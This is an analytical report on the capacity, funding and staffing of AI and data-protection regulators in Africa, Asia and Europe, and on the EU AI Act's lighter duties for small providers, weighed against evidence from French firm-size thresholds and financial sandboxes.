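The EU's AI Office has around 140 staff, according to *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (2026) by Chowdhury and Das, former civil servants from Bangladesh who now study AI at the University of Melbourne. Europe needs more staff than this to regulate AI, because the AI Office mainly supervises general-purpose models and national authorities handle products such as CV-screening tools.

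Many member states were late in designating those national authorities. Chowdhury and Das report that only eight of the 27 had formally designated enforcement bodies by August 2025, a deadline their own governments had agreed to. Deasey-Weinstein, writing after May 2026, gives the same number, but only for the "single points of contact" that each country has to name. A country can have an enforcement body without having named its contact, so more than eight countries may have had some kind of enforcement body.

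Naming a regulator does not guarantee much enforcement. Portugal's data protection authority issued only two fines in 2025 and blamed its resources and legal procedures, according to PPC Land's *Portugal's data watchdog issued just 2 fines in all of 2025*. Defendants must submit documents on paper, which staff then digitise and send back.

### Kenya's data protection office

AI legislation in Africa is at an early stage. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes bills pending in Kenya and Nigeria, and non-binding strategies or draft policies in about 13 countries. The best evidence on what enforcement would cost therefore comes from data protection regulators, which might also be asked to enforce AI laws.

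Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner began work in November 2020. In its early days it asked the Treasury for 50 million Kenyan shillings and received 11 million, according to The Standard's *Data Commissioner laments Sh11m budget*. The office's *Strategic Plan FY 2022/3* (2021) shows that in October 2021 the office had ten staff, all on one-year loans from two ministries. The government had approved 92 posts, but the office wanted 222.

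The approved posts show why a regulator has a minimum size. Of the 92, 35 were for support staff such as accountants, drivers and personnel officers. The headquarters divisions for inspections, complaints and enforcement had five posts each.

The plan is also the source of a widely repeated figure, that the office lacked 76% of the money it needed. King'ori and Dorwart (2022), in *A Look into DPA Strategies in the African Continent*, reported the figure without saying which year it covered. Bhatti (2026), in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, applied it to the whole plan and concluded that the office had barely a quarter of the funding and capacity it required. But the 76% is for the first year only. The plan's forecasts can now be compared with the audited accounts in the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection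 Commissioner*:

| Year to June | Need (KSh million) | Funding the plan expected | Actual funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,131 | 270 | 270 |
| 2024 | 500 | 473 | 911 |
| 2025 | 1,784 | 1,784 | 867 |
| All three years | 3,415 | 2,527 | 2,047 |

The plan forecast a gap of 26% over the three years. The actual gap was about 40%, because the large increase expected in the third year did not happen. The first year's actual figure is the allocation reported in The Star's *Low funding, enforcement impeding Kenya's data control* (2024), while the other two are total revenue from the accounts. The "need" is the regulator's own estimate, and it had a reason to estimate high because it was asking for money. Another table in the plan puts the three-year total at KSh 3,612 million.

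Even with this shortfall, the office has grown a lot. It had roughly 100 staff by 2025, judging by the auditor's remark that two employees made up about 2% of the workforce. It spent KSh 822 million that year, or about $64,000 per employee at 129 shillings to the dollar. Only a quarter of that spending went on pay.

In the same year the office registered 6,965 organisations that handle personal data, carried out 46 audits or inspections and reviewed 76 impact assessments. If an AI law also required it to check an assessment for every high-risk system, that work would compete for the same few specialists. The commissioner also complained that the Treasury released money late, which delayed planned work.

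The office's plan for 2025–2029 would cost KSh 12.64 billion, according to Kenya News Agency (2025). Citizen Digital's *Kenya strengthens data governance with new ODPC strategic plan* puts the funding gap at KSh 3.7 billion, or 29%. That estimate looks optimistic, because covering the rest of the plan would take almost KSh 1.8 billion a year for five years, about twice the office's revenue in 2025.

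### Cape Verde, Rwanda and Bangladesh

King'ori and Dorwart found that Cape Verde's data protection authority had issued 1,307 authorisations for international data transfers since its creation in 2015, an average of about 180 a year. They found no published fines, though there may have been unpublished ones. Bhatti cites them but attributes the more than 1,300 authorisations to 2022 alone and writes that the authority imposed no fines.

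Some of the authorisations may not have concerned transfers. Cape Verdean law requires prior approval for certain kinds of data processing inside the country, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Cape Verde*, and the authority's internal rules (CNPD, 2026) list authorising data processing among its staff's tasks. The corrected figures still suggest that the office spent much of its time on permits, but at a rate of three or four a week.

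Chowdhury and Das report that Rwanda's AI policy, approved in April 2023, would cost $76.5 million over five years, and that the government had mobilised $1.2 million, or 1.6%, as of 2023. The percentage is low partly because a government seldom raises five years' money in the year it approves a policy. The policy also aims to improve healthcare, farming and rural services, and enforcing an AI law would cost far less than $76.5 million. A better sign of weak capacity is that Rwanda's Responsible AI Office had still not opened when Chowdhury and Das wrote in April 2026. Ghana's promised office of the same name and Indonesia's promised AI ethics council did not exist either.

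Bangladesh's AI policy, released in early 2026, proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an oversight committee with some of the powers of a court. Chowdhury and Das expect one of the new bodies, a data governance authority, to start with about a dozen officials on loan from the government's technology division, most of them with no background in machine learning. Kenya's office started similarly. If all seven bodies began with twelve people, Bangladesh would have 84 officials, which might be enough for one working regulator. But each body would need its own director and accounts, and few would have an engineer.

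A government that cannot pay for its own experts may accept help from companies it will later regulate. Chowdhury and Das say that Google committed $2.1 million to developing Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy, and that the strategy drew on a Google report recommending that organisations use cloud services first. Google's interest in selling cloud services does not prove the advice was bad, but reliance on such help is a drawback of weak capacity that does not appear in budgets.

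### What the AGILE Index measures

Chowdhury and Das, citing the AGILE Index, report that middle-income countries trail high-income ones by over 40 percentage points in their capacity to put regulation into practice. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares 40 countries. The first edition, in 2024, covered 14 countries and combined 39 indicators in four groups: how far AI has developed in a country, the conditions for governing it, the laws and other instruments in place, and how effective they are.

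A gap in index points does not mean that richer countries enforce 40% more of their rules. Because the score includes AI development, a country may also score low for having few AI companies, however good its regulator is. The first edition covered the G7, the five original BRICS countries, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, none of which is a low-income country. The 2025 edition includes more income levels, but its 40 countries are only about a fifth of the world's total. The comparison that Chowdhury and Das quote stops at middle-income countries, so it provides little evidence about low-income countries such as Malawi or Mozambique.

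The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) is broader than the AGILE comparison. It covers 135 countries, using evidence from November 2023 to September 2025, according to EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. It considers government action as well as adopted laws, and gives credit for early initiatives in countries with no formal framework. It found a widening divide between countries with enforceable rules and countries that rely on voluntary ones. The index is better evidence about poor countries than the AGILE comparison, but budgets and staff numbers are more informative than either about whether a country can enforce its rules.

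### What firms pay in fees

King'ori and Dorwart found that African regulators short of money are looking for other income, including registration fees, filing fees and penalties. Their review looked closely at seven countries, among them Kenya and Nigeria. Fees move part of the cost of enforcement from taxpayers to firms.

Kenyan firms so far provide very little of the data protection office's income. The office collected KSh 57.2 million in registration fees in the year to June 2025, or 6.5% of its cash income. That is about KSh 8,200 ($64) for each of the 6,965 registrations. The average is rough, because the total may include renewals and other charges, and it doesn't show any difference between what small and large organisations pay.

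The table compares this average with the fee that the same number of registrants would have to pay if fees covered the office's whole budget of KSh 860 million:

| Firm's yearly revenue | Average fee in 2025 (KSh 8,200) | Fee that covers the whole budget (KSh 124,000) |
|---|---|---|
| KSh 1 million ($7,750) | 0.8% | 12% |
| KSh 5 million ($38,800) | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| KSh 100 million ($775,000) | 0.01% | 0.1% |

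A flat fee is another fixed cost, but at its present level it is small compared with the cost of compliance itself. Going by a rough estimate from the EU's 2021 cost study, compliance for one high-risk AI system might cost an exporter in Nairobi €10,000. If the regulator had to fund itself from flat fees, the fee would be a serious burden for a very small firm. Many small firms would probably not register if the fee were fifteen times higher. Charging large firms more would help, but Kenya may not have enough of them to make up the difference.

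Licensing could also add to firms' costs. According to Okolo and Raji, a Kenyan bill of 2023 would set up a professional society for robotics and AI and impose licensing requirements. They report criticism that the bill is too narrow and has no effective means of enforcement. Without effective enforcement, firms that obeyed the law would pay for licences, but the public would get little protection from firms that ignored it.

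### When nobody enforces the law

A firm that cares only about money will comply if compliance costs less than the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Kenya's office registered more than 11,000 organisations under its previous plan, by its own count, and inspected 46 in the year to June 2025. If it had picked them at random from the register, each would have had a chance of inspection of about 0.4%. A $10,000 fine would then have an expected cost of about $42 a year, less than a specialist lawyer charges for an hour in many cities.

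The risk is higher for a firm that annoys its customers, because complaints also lead to investigations, but the fines are small. In *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria*, Juma and Faturoti (2025) report that Kenya's regulator issued more decisions than any other African regulator they reviewed for 2023, with fines totalling about $124,700. In the year to June 2025, the Kenyan regulator received only KSh 754,000 (about $5,800) in fines and penalties. The years differ, so this does not show how much of the earlier total it collected.

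A regulator that imposes low fines is not necessarily weak. Nigeria's fines totalled more than ₦350 million, a few hundred thousand dollars at the time, yet Juma and Faturoti judge that Kenya has made measurable progress while Nigeria is still struggling with the basics. King'ori and Dorwart report that Tunisia's authority issued 117 fines in 2020, so a middle-income country can enforce a data law if it chooses to.

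An unenforced law gives people little protection, but it also costs firms little, which weakens the claim that copying EU rules necessarily does severe harm to local business. Chowdhury and Das argue that such a law is itself harmful, because it leads citizens to believe they are protected and investors to believe there is a working regulator. They don't measure either effect. Their argument is most convincing in the case of someone who is denied a loan because of a biased credit score and then finds that no one at the complaints office can examine the model.

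Some countries have a data protection law but no regulator. TechTrendsKE's *39 African Nations Enact Data Laws, 34 Form Regulators* counts five such countries in Africa. Angola passed its law in 2011 and set up an authority by decree only in 2016. During such a gap, a cautious firm may spend money on compliance without a regulator to tell it whether it has understood the rules.

### Who bears the cost of selective enforcement

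A regulator with a handful of inspectors has to choose whom to inspect. Bhatti argues that India's data protection board will pursue only large technology companies and leave smaller firms largely unregulated. She cites an estimate that the board must oversee 600 million entities. That is hard to believe, since it would mean about two for every five people in India, but her main point is plausible without it. Concentrating on large firms can be sensible because each inspection protects more people, but it does not help job applicants whom a small vendor's tool has marked down.

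A firm can be visible to the public without being large. The Kenyan decisions that Juma and Faturoti describe involved lenders, schools, entertainment businesses and companies dealing in digital identity and digital currency. Many of these deal directly with the public, so people know whom to complain about. A vendor that sells AI software to banks is much less visible, even if its model causes the mistake behind a complaint.

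The burden of enforcement can also fall on firms that try to comply. A firm that applies for permission to send data abroad pays for the application and waits for an answer, while one that sends the data without asking does neither. King'ori and Dorwart found that most African authorities had focused on authorisations and registration and issued few penalties. They suggested that tight budgets may be the reason, since investigations are expensive. As under the GDPR, firms that follow the rules then compete with firms that have avoided the cost, though nobody has measured how often this happens.

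Ministries control the budgets of most African data protection authorities, according to Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Protection Legislation in Africa*. This may also make it hard to enforce rules against government bodies, because an authority risks next year's funding if it investigates the software of the ministry it depends on. Private firms could therefore face most of the enforcement even where the state is the largest user of high-risk AI.

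## Lighter duties for small providers: what the laws grant and what tests show

A small firm that obeys the law regardless of enforcement benefits only if the law requires less of it. It saves nothing if a regulator with few inspectors never visits. The EU AI Act has contained lighter duties for small providers since 2024, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended several of them to larger companies.

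### What the AI Act grants, and to whom

The concessions depend on a provider's size class. A microenterprise has fewer than 10 staff, an SME fewer than 250 and a small mid-cap fewer than 750. Each class also has financial limits. According to the law firm Steptoe, a small mid-cap must have either a turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet total of no more than €129 million.

| Concession | SMEs | Small mid-caps | Cost it reduces |
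|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical form | Yes | Yes | Writing the technical file |
| Quality system in proportion to size | Yes | Yes | Setting up and running the system |
| Simplified parts of the quality system | Yes, if no partner or linked enterprises | No | Setting up and running the system |
| Lower fees for outside assessment | Yes | No | The notified body's bill |
| Free use of national sandboxes | Yes, apart from exceptional costs | No | Legal advice |
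| Priority in national sandboxes | Yes, with an office or branch in the EU | No | Waiting time |
| Priority in the AI Office's sandbox | Yes | Yes | Waiting time |
| Fines capped at the lower of two limits | Yes | Yes, except for banned practices | None |

Small mid-caps have gained privileged access only to the AI Office's sandbox, although Steptoe lists privileged access to sandboxes in general among their new benefits. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules on national sandboxes and assessment fees still mention only SMEs.

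The simplified form might save the ten-person company with the CV-screening tool about €2,400 in writing costs, the same as for a private college. Notified bodies must accept the form, which helps a small maker of medical devices but not a company that assesses its own product. Customers don't have to accept it, so a large employer could still ask for the full file. A company that wants to simplify must use the Commission's form, and the amendment sets no deadline for the Commission to produce it.

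The quality management system is a much larger expense, so relief here could matter more. The rule that the system should be proportionate to the provider's size predates the amendment, which only names SMEs and small mid-caps as the main examples.

The simplified version of the quality system is a more substantial change. Until July 2026 only microenterprises could use it, and the CV-screening company was one employee too large. It now qualifies. Scaled down to ten people, the cost study's figures imply that a quality system would cost the company €44,000 to €88,000 to set up. If simplification removed a quarter of that, it would save €11,000 to €22,000. Nobody can yet say whether a quarter is realistic, because the Commission still has to write guidelines on which parts a company may simplify. The duties on risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and incident reporting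 stay the same.

The company would lose this concession if it had a partner enterprise, roughly another firm that owns at least 25% of it. Some investors, such as venture capital funds, do not normally count. A start-up that sold 30% of its shares to a large software company would therefore have to run the ordinary quality system, even if the investor gave it no help with compliance.

Reduced assessment fees don't help companies that assess themselves. For other companies, the Act calls for fees to fall in proportion to the provider's size and market but sets no percentage. The certification group BSI offers discounts of 10% to 20%, which would presumably satisfy this.

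A sandbox could replace some of the legal advice that the 2021 study left out of its estimates. The regulator explains what the law requires, and at the end it issues a report that assessors and other authorities must take into account favourably. A participant that follows the agreed plan in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, though it remains liable for any damage it causes. But it has to draw up the plan with the regulator, which takes time that a ten-person company may not have.

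Capped fines do not reduce the cost of compliance. The maximum fine for most breaches of the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large firms and whichever is lower for SMEs and small mid-caps. A firm with revenue of €800,000 therefore risks a fine of at most €24,000, less than a third of the €85,000 that compliance might cost it in the first year. If it considered only the fine and the cost of compliance, it would not comply. The more serious threat is that an authority orders its product off the market.

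The cap protects small mid-caps less when they use AI in a banned way. The limits for this violation are €35 million or 7% of turnover. An SME with a turnover of €40 million would pay at most €2.8 million, while a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could pay the full €35 million.

### Whether the changes are mostly cosmetic

The European Commission argues that helping small mid-caps would encourage companies to grow. A company that hires its 250th employee stops being an SME and faces many more obligations at once. In a text reproduced by the Norwegian legal database Europalov, the Commission calls this a "cliff-edge" that discourages expansion and counts nearly 38,000 small mid-caps in the EU. According to the amendment's recitals, these companies tend to grow faster and innovate more than SMEs but have similar trouble with paperwork, though the recitals give no figures for either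 claim.

The recitals also state that none of the changes will reduce protection. This is plausible for the simplified form, because the company still has to do the work the form describes. The claim is harder to assess for the quality system until the guidelines exist.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time. The unfinished technical standards are supposed to suit fields as different as healthcare and policing. The amendment lets one notified body assess a product under several laws at once, but this works only if enough assessors are qualified in all of them, and such assessors are scarce. A start-up that does not know which assessments it needs may remain unsure for longer. Raposo thinks this uncertainty favours companies with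 plenty of lawyers, money and time.

She is largely right about the CV-screening company, because its engineering work stays the same. Her criticism is weaker on the simplified quality system, which she does not discuss and which is new for every company with 10 to 249 staff.

Delaying an €85,000 expense by sixteen months also saves a company about €10,000 if it borrows at 10%, and about €18,000 if it borrows at 20%. The delay may therefore be worth more to the company than the simplified form, although job applicants go without the Act's protection in the meantime.

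Raposo also objects that companies get little in return for inviting regulators to look closely at their products in the sandboxes. They receive no tax relief and no protection from claims for damages. She cites a January 2026 warning from the EU's data protection authorities that the proposal did not explicitly involve them in the AI Office's sandbox. The final text partly addresses this by requiring sandboxes that handle personal data to involve the competent data protection authorities, and by requiring the Commission to write detailed rules on their role.

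Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry complained the EU's wider deregulation drive was too slow, while digital-rights groups said it went too far. The savings that supporters quote also come from this wider drive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, gives a figure of €5 billion by 2029, which covers changes to privacy, cookie and data-sharing rules as well as the AI Act. It is therefore not an estimate of what small AI providers will save.

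### Thresholds in the United States and India

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to almost no small firms. Both address catastrophic risks from the most powerful general-purpose models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Duties such as publishing a safety framework apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In California, a developer below that limit whose model exceeds the computing threshold must still publish some information about the model and report serious safety incidents. A vendor of CV-screening software has no duties under either law unless it trains such a model itself.

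A revenue limit this high is unlikely to stop companies from growing. If the extra duties cost a developer $5 million a year, that would be 1% of its revenue at the limit, so it would be unlikely to turn away customers to avoid them. But revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. A new laboratory with billions from investors and few customers could train a very capable model and stay under the limit.

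Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, excused deployers (those who use AI systems) with fewer than 50 full-time employees from writing a risk management policy and an impact assessment. The exemption applied if they used the system as its developer intended, did not train it on their own data, and passed on the developer's own assessment to consumers. They still had to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination and tell people when the system influenced an important decision. The law had no similar exemption for small developers, so the ten-person company would have had to prepare documentation for its customers. Legislators later postponed the law.

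India's data protection act of 2023 places heavier duties on organisations that the government designates as "significant data fiduciaries", with no automatic size limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) traces this category to section 10 of the act and rule 13 of its rules. The government considers how much personal data an organisation handles, how sensitive the data are, what risk they pose to people's rights, and broader concerns such as national security. A designated organisation must appoint a data protection officer based in India, hire an independent auditor and carry out regular impact assessments. The act also lets the government exempt some organisations, including start-ups, from certain duties.

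In theory, an exemption should depend on how many people a product reaches and how badly it could hurt them. India's criteria come closer to this than a count of employees does. They also set no fixed number to stay under, so firms have less reason to limit their growth. But a company cannot work out for itself whether it will be on the list, and the government needs to know a great deal about companies to choose well.

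Every one of these tests can miss a harmful system:

| Test | Where it applies | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Colorado's 2024 law, for deployers | A recruitment agency with 40 employees that screens 100,000 applicants a year |
| Staff and finances | Concessions in the EU AI Act | A small vendor with several very large customers |
| Revenue | California and New York | A capable model from a laboratory with few sales |
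| Computing power | EU duties on general-purpose models; California and New York | A simple credit-scoring model that a laptop can train |
| Listed uses | EU high-risk duties | Software that sets car insurance prices |
| Official designation | India | A vendor the government has not noticed |

Staff numbers are becoming a worse guide to a firm's size as AI lets small teams run large businesses. The EU definition of an SME does not fully correct for this, because a firm has to stay within only one of the two financial limits. A software company with 60 employees and a turnover of €300 million would still be an SME if its balance sheet total stayed below €43 million.

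The computing power used in training helps regulators find the largest general-purpose models before anyone knows what they can do. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the Commission can designate smaller ones. Raposo points out that only a few leading developers can say with confidence whether they exceed the limit. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed limit misses a larger number of capable models each year. Computing power is the wrong test for models used in decisions about jobs and loans, because even a very simple model can be used to reject millions of people.

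A list of uses deals with those decisions directly, but lawmakers have to anticipate each use. The AI Act covers systems that set prices for life and health insurance but not car insurance. The list also treats a tool with five customers like one with five thousand, which is why the EU added concessions based on size. Combining the tests for use and size makes the relief more precise, but a firm has to check its status under both.

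### French firms that stop at 49 employees

Many French labour rules apply once a company has 50 employees. It must then create a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and report to the labour ministry in more detail. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 to measure how companies reacted to the threshold and what the rules cost them.

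In most countries, the number of firms falls as size increases, forming a straight line on logarithmic scales. The French line has a bulge just below 50 employees, a dip between 50 and about 60, and then a second straight stretch slightly lower than the first.

The researchers inferred the cost from that drop. If a company pays extra for each employee once it passes the limit, it hires fewer people than it otherwise would, and every size class above the limit contains fewer firms than the first line predicts. A bigger drop implies a higher cost. The rules had the same effect as a tax on labour of 2.3% in manufacturing, 3.5% in transport and 0.8% in business services, according to a summary by Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2017), *Size-based regulations and firm growth*. The method relies on what companies do rather than what they report in surveys, so they cannot exaggerate their costs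 to influence legislators.

Small costs can hold back growth because a company loses little by staying slightly below its ideal size. In one of the paper's examples, output rises with the square root of the workforce. A company that would ideally have m employees, but stops at N, then gives up a yearly profit of

w(√m − √N)²

where w is one employee's yearly wage. With an ideal size of 61 and a limit of 49, the loss is only about two-thirds of one wage. If passing the limit costs more than that, the company stays at 49.

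The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect at 250 employees, where the AI Act's simplified quality system ends. If the simplification saves €25,000 a year and an employee costs €50,000, a company that would otherwise have up to 271 employees would do better to stop at 249. If the EU extended the concession to 750 employees, the same saving would hold back companies that would otherwise have up to 788. Far fewer companies are that size, so the higher limit would affect fewer of them, but the incentive to stay below it would remain. In practice the effect should be weaker, because a company that expects to keep growing would not sacrifice years of expansion to save €25,000 a year.

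The French rules also did harm beyond the firms near the limit. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the rules reduced output by 3.4%, mostly through unemployment. Regulated companies wanted fewer workers, and wages could not fall enough for other companies to hire the rest, partly because of the minimum wage and union agreements. With fully flexible wages, the loss would have been 1.3%. Workers lost most. Small firms gained because they avoided the rules and paid lower wages, and their profits rose by about 7% in the flexible-wage version of the model.

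The 1.3% figure is based on the assumption that everything companies spend on the rules is wasted. If the money pays for something of equal value, such as a works council that employees want, the loss with flexible wages falls to 0.02% of output. In this model, therefore, holding back the better firms did little damage by itself. The estimates also leave out the public benefits of the rules, as the 2017 summary acknowledges, and do not show whether France would do better to abolish the rules or apply them to everyone.

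The AI Act should have a much smaller effect on wages and employment, because only companies with high-risk systems bear its heaviest costs, and these do not rise with every new employee. But one form of avoidance could easily carry over from France, where some companies split into several legal entities, each below the limit. The AI Act's condition about partner and linked enterprises prevents a company from doing this to get the simplified quality system, but the simplified technical form has no such explicit condition. Whether a company could split itself up to use the form depends on the same unclear reference to the SME definition that affects public colleges.

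Relief based on a company's age, such as a concession for its first five years, would give it no reason to stay small. The 2017 summary cites US evidence that young firms create many of the new jobs, while older small firms often shed them. Fixed costs also hurt new firms most. However, a new company's product can do as much harm as an old one's.

### A GDPR exemption that few firms could use

The GDPR requires organisations to keep a record of what personal data they process, why they process it and who receives it. Article 30 exempts those with fewer than 250 staff, which would cover nearly every company in Europe. But the exemption does not apply to processing that is more than occasional, that is likely to put people's rights at risk, or that involves sensitive information such as health data or criminal convictions.

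A bakery with six employees has to keep records of its payroll processing because it pays them every month, not occasionally. It also has to keep records of how it handles their sick notes, because these are health data. The exemption might cover a single customer survey, but it barely reduces the fixed cost, since the owner still has to learn the rules and set up a record for the payroll and sick notes.

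In May 2025 the Commission proposed a wider exemption, under which organisations with fewer than 750 staff would need to keep records only for processing likely to pose a high risk. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains that the same package created the class of small mid-caps. Taylor Wessing reports that in July 2025 the EU's data protection authorities asked why the text referred to organisations with fewer than 750 employees instead of using the new definitions. They also wanted it to make clear that an exempt organisation needs records only for its high-risk processing.

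The European Parliament raised the limit to 1,000 staff. According to Agence Europe, negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on the same figure in June 2026, with a turnover of up to €200 million or a balance sheet of up to €172 million. The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms* describes the deal as provisional, so Parliament and the member states still had to adopt it formally.

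An article from the privacy association IAPP calls the result a "halfway attempt at simplification". A company still has to decide which of its processing is high-risk and write an impact assessment where the law requires one. Many companies will keep records anyway, because they need to know what data they hold. Public authorities get no exemption. The saving is therefore probably modest, and smallest for companies that only need to update an existing record.

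The deal also gives the EU two definitions of a small mid-cap, because the AI Act keeps the limit of 750 staff. Unless the EU aligns them, a company with 850 employees will count as a small mid-cap when it records its customers' data but as a large enterprise when it writes a technical file, so it will need an extra legal check.

### What sandboxes have achieved

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2016, letting young companies test financial products on real customers under its supervision. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche, 2024) found that companies raised 15% more capital after they entered, and their chance of raising any capital rose by half. Entrants were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

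The sandbox's effect on fundraising is hard to measure because the regulator chose the entrants. In the first two rounds it accepted 50 of 146 applicants, looking for products that were new, useful to consumers and ready to test. Investors like the same qualities, so many of these companies might have raised more money than the others even without the sandbox. In a simple comparison of accepted and rejected applicants, the regulator's skill in picking good companies would look like an effect of the sandbox.

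Companies entered the sandbox in successive groups, so Cornelli and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing those already in it with those that had not yet joined but were later accepted. This is much better than comparing entrants with rejected applicants, but it cannot fully rule out that companies apply just when their prospects improve, for example because a product is nearly finished and investors are already interested.

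Even if the whole effect is real, it is not a measure of lower compliance costs. The researchers found signs that the sandbox reduced regulatory costs, but also that it reassured investors who knew little about the companies. That reassurance depends partly on selective admission, because investors could infer nothing about quality if the regulator admitted every applicant. Some of the extra capital may also have been diverted from companies outside the sandbox.

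An AI company may gain less from a sandbox than a financial company does. A start-up that wants to offer banking services usually needs a licence before it can serve anyone, and the UK sandbox offered a restricted licence that was easier to get. The CV-screening company can assess its own product and start selling without a licence, so the main benefit of a sandbox would be an official's opinion on whether it has understood the law.

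There is little evidence from AI sandboxes. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) report in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* that Spain has opened one for high-risk systems. They argue that sandboxes give companies legal certainty and help them prove compliance faster, but they describe how the scheme should work and don't measure the hours or money saved. Two of the four authors work for companies in the Adevinta group, which runs online marketplaces. This makes their support for regulation more interesting, though a large group can afford compliance more easily than a start-up.

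The Spanish government chose twelve systems for its sandbox in 2025. That is enough to find out which instructions confuse companies, but far too few for a statistical comparison like the British one. Such schemes can also reach only a small part of the market. If all 27 member states ran a sandbox of that size, they would take 324 systems a year, but the simplified form is open to every small provider, even if it saves each of them less than a sandbox would.

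More evidence should come from the annual reports required by the AI Act. Each national authority must report on its sandbox's results, including incidents and lessons learnt, starting one year after the sandbox opens. If an authority opens its sandbox at the August 2027 deadline, its first report will be due in August 2028, eight months after the high-risk duties begin to apply to CV-screening tools.

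## Proposals for poorer countries and the objections to them

The EU's relief for small providers reduces some paperwork for a software exporter in Nairobi, but it does not help a government that cannot staff a regulator. Proposals for poorer countries address other costs. Some call for these countries to reject EU-style law, and others for them to strengthen their regulators first, share regulators with their neighbours, or persuade rich countries to accept evidence produced elsewhere.

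### Rejecting EU-style law

Bhatti argues in a January 2026 paper for the Center for Data Innovation that the EU uses access to its market to push its rules on countries that had no say in them. In her view, those rules raise costs, restrict the use of data and put local firms at a disadvantage to Western ones. She wants those countries to write their own flexible rules and to cooperate with their neighbours through voluntary schemes.

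This would spare firms that sell only at home the fixed cost of an EU-style technical file. Exporters to Europe would save much less, because they would still have to meet the AI Act.

According to *About the Center*, the Center for Data Innovation belongs to ITIF. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, but does not give amounts or purposes. The conflict of interest is clearest where Bhatti opposes EU-style competition and platform rules, which bind several of these donors directly. It is less clear for AI law, because high fixed compliance costs can also protect a large company from small rivals.

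Some of Bhatti's evidence does not support her conclusions, regardless of who funded her work. Most of it concerns data protection. Of the 21 countries in her table, 16 had adopted or proposed GDPR-style rules by August 2025, but only Brazil, Peru and Turkey had adopted or proposed rules like the AI Act.

She also cites an ITIF study which found that restrictions on data flows cut gross output by 9.1% in South Africa and 7.8% in Indonesia between 2013 and 2018. Compliance with copies of the GDPR did not cause those losses, because the GDPR applied only from May 2018, most of South Africa's data protection act took effect in 2020, and Indonesia passed its own in 2022.

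### Whether the GDPR requires local storage

Bhatti lists data localisation, a duty to keep data inside a country, among the GDPR's provisions. She says this duty forces poorer countries to build data centres they lack the electricity and skilled staff to run.

This misstates the law. The GDPR has no general rule that personal data must stay in the EU. Indian exporters handled European data under contractual clauses, a route Bhatti herself describes later in the paper. The EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, has also issued guidance on how the GDPR's transfer duties apply when a foreign recipient sends the data on again, which would be pointless if the data could not leave the EU.

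Her claim is stronger as a description of practice. After the EU's highest court tightened the conditions for transfers in 2020, the board drafted strict guidance on the checks that companies must make. Swire and Mayo (2020) warned the board about the effects of "hard data localisation", including technical obstacles to providing online services. In comments collected by the Cross-Border Data Forum, a business group estimated that local storage requirements raise hosting costs by 30% to 60%. These are warnings, not measurements, and they come from people who wanted looser guidance. Still, a small firm that cannot afford the checks may well decide to keep its data in Europe.

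Poorer countries that require local storage have usually added that rule themselves. Kenya's data protection act, for example, lets a minister require certain processing to take place on servers in Kenya, on grounds such as the state's strategic interests. The GDPR contains no such power, so a government that rejected the GDPR but kept this power would still impose the cost of local storage.

Bhatti also cites Malaysia, where a state government rejected almost 30% of data centre applications in the last five months of 2024 because of the strain on water and electricity. This shows strong demand for data centres, but it does not help her case either, because it does not link that demand to privacy law.

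### Who sells privacy technology in Brazil

Bhatti also argues that copying the GDPR enriched foreign suppliers. In Brazil, she writes, the number of Western firms selling privacy technology rose from 0 to 17 in 2021, while only four domestic firms sold it. She cites Gadoni Canaan's *The effects on local innovation arising from replicating the GDPR* (2023), which took the numbers from an IAPP report on vendors.

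His paper gives 17 as the number of all privacy vendors operating in Brazil in one passage, and as the number of Western ones in another. If the 17 includes the four domestic firms, there were 13 foreign ones.

Either way, these are counts of firms, not sales, so they cannot show who earned the money. One large Brazilian vendor could outsell a dozen foreign firms with a few customers each. The paper puts Brazil's market at $3 billion and the world's at $1 billion in 2020, so the two figures must be based on different definitions and do not settle the question.

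Foreign vendors probably lead in privacy software. Gadoni Canaan reports that seven US companies hold more than 70% of the world market for it. But international companies also hold more than 70% of Brazil's overall software market, most of which has nothing to do with privacy law. Their lead therefore looks like a general feature of the software business rather than a result of copying the GDPR.

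Software is also only one part of compliance spending, and the vendor counts are evidence only about imported tools. A Brazilian firm pays its own staff and local lawyers too, and that money stays in the country.

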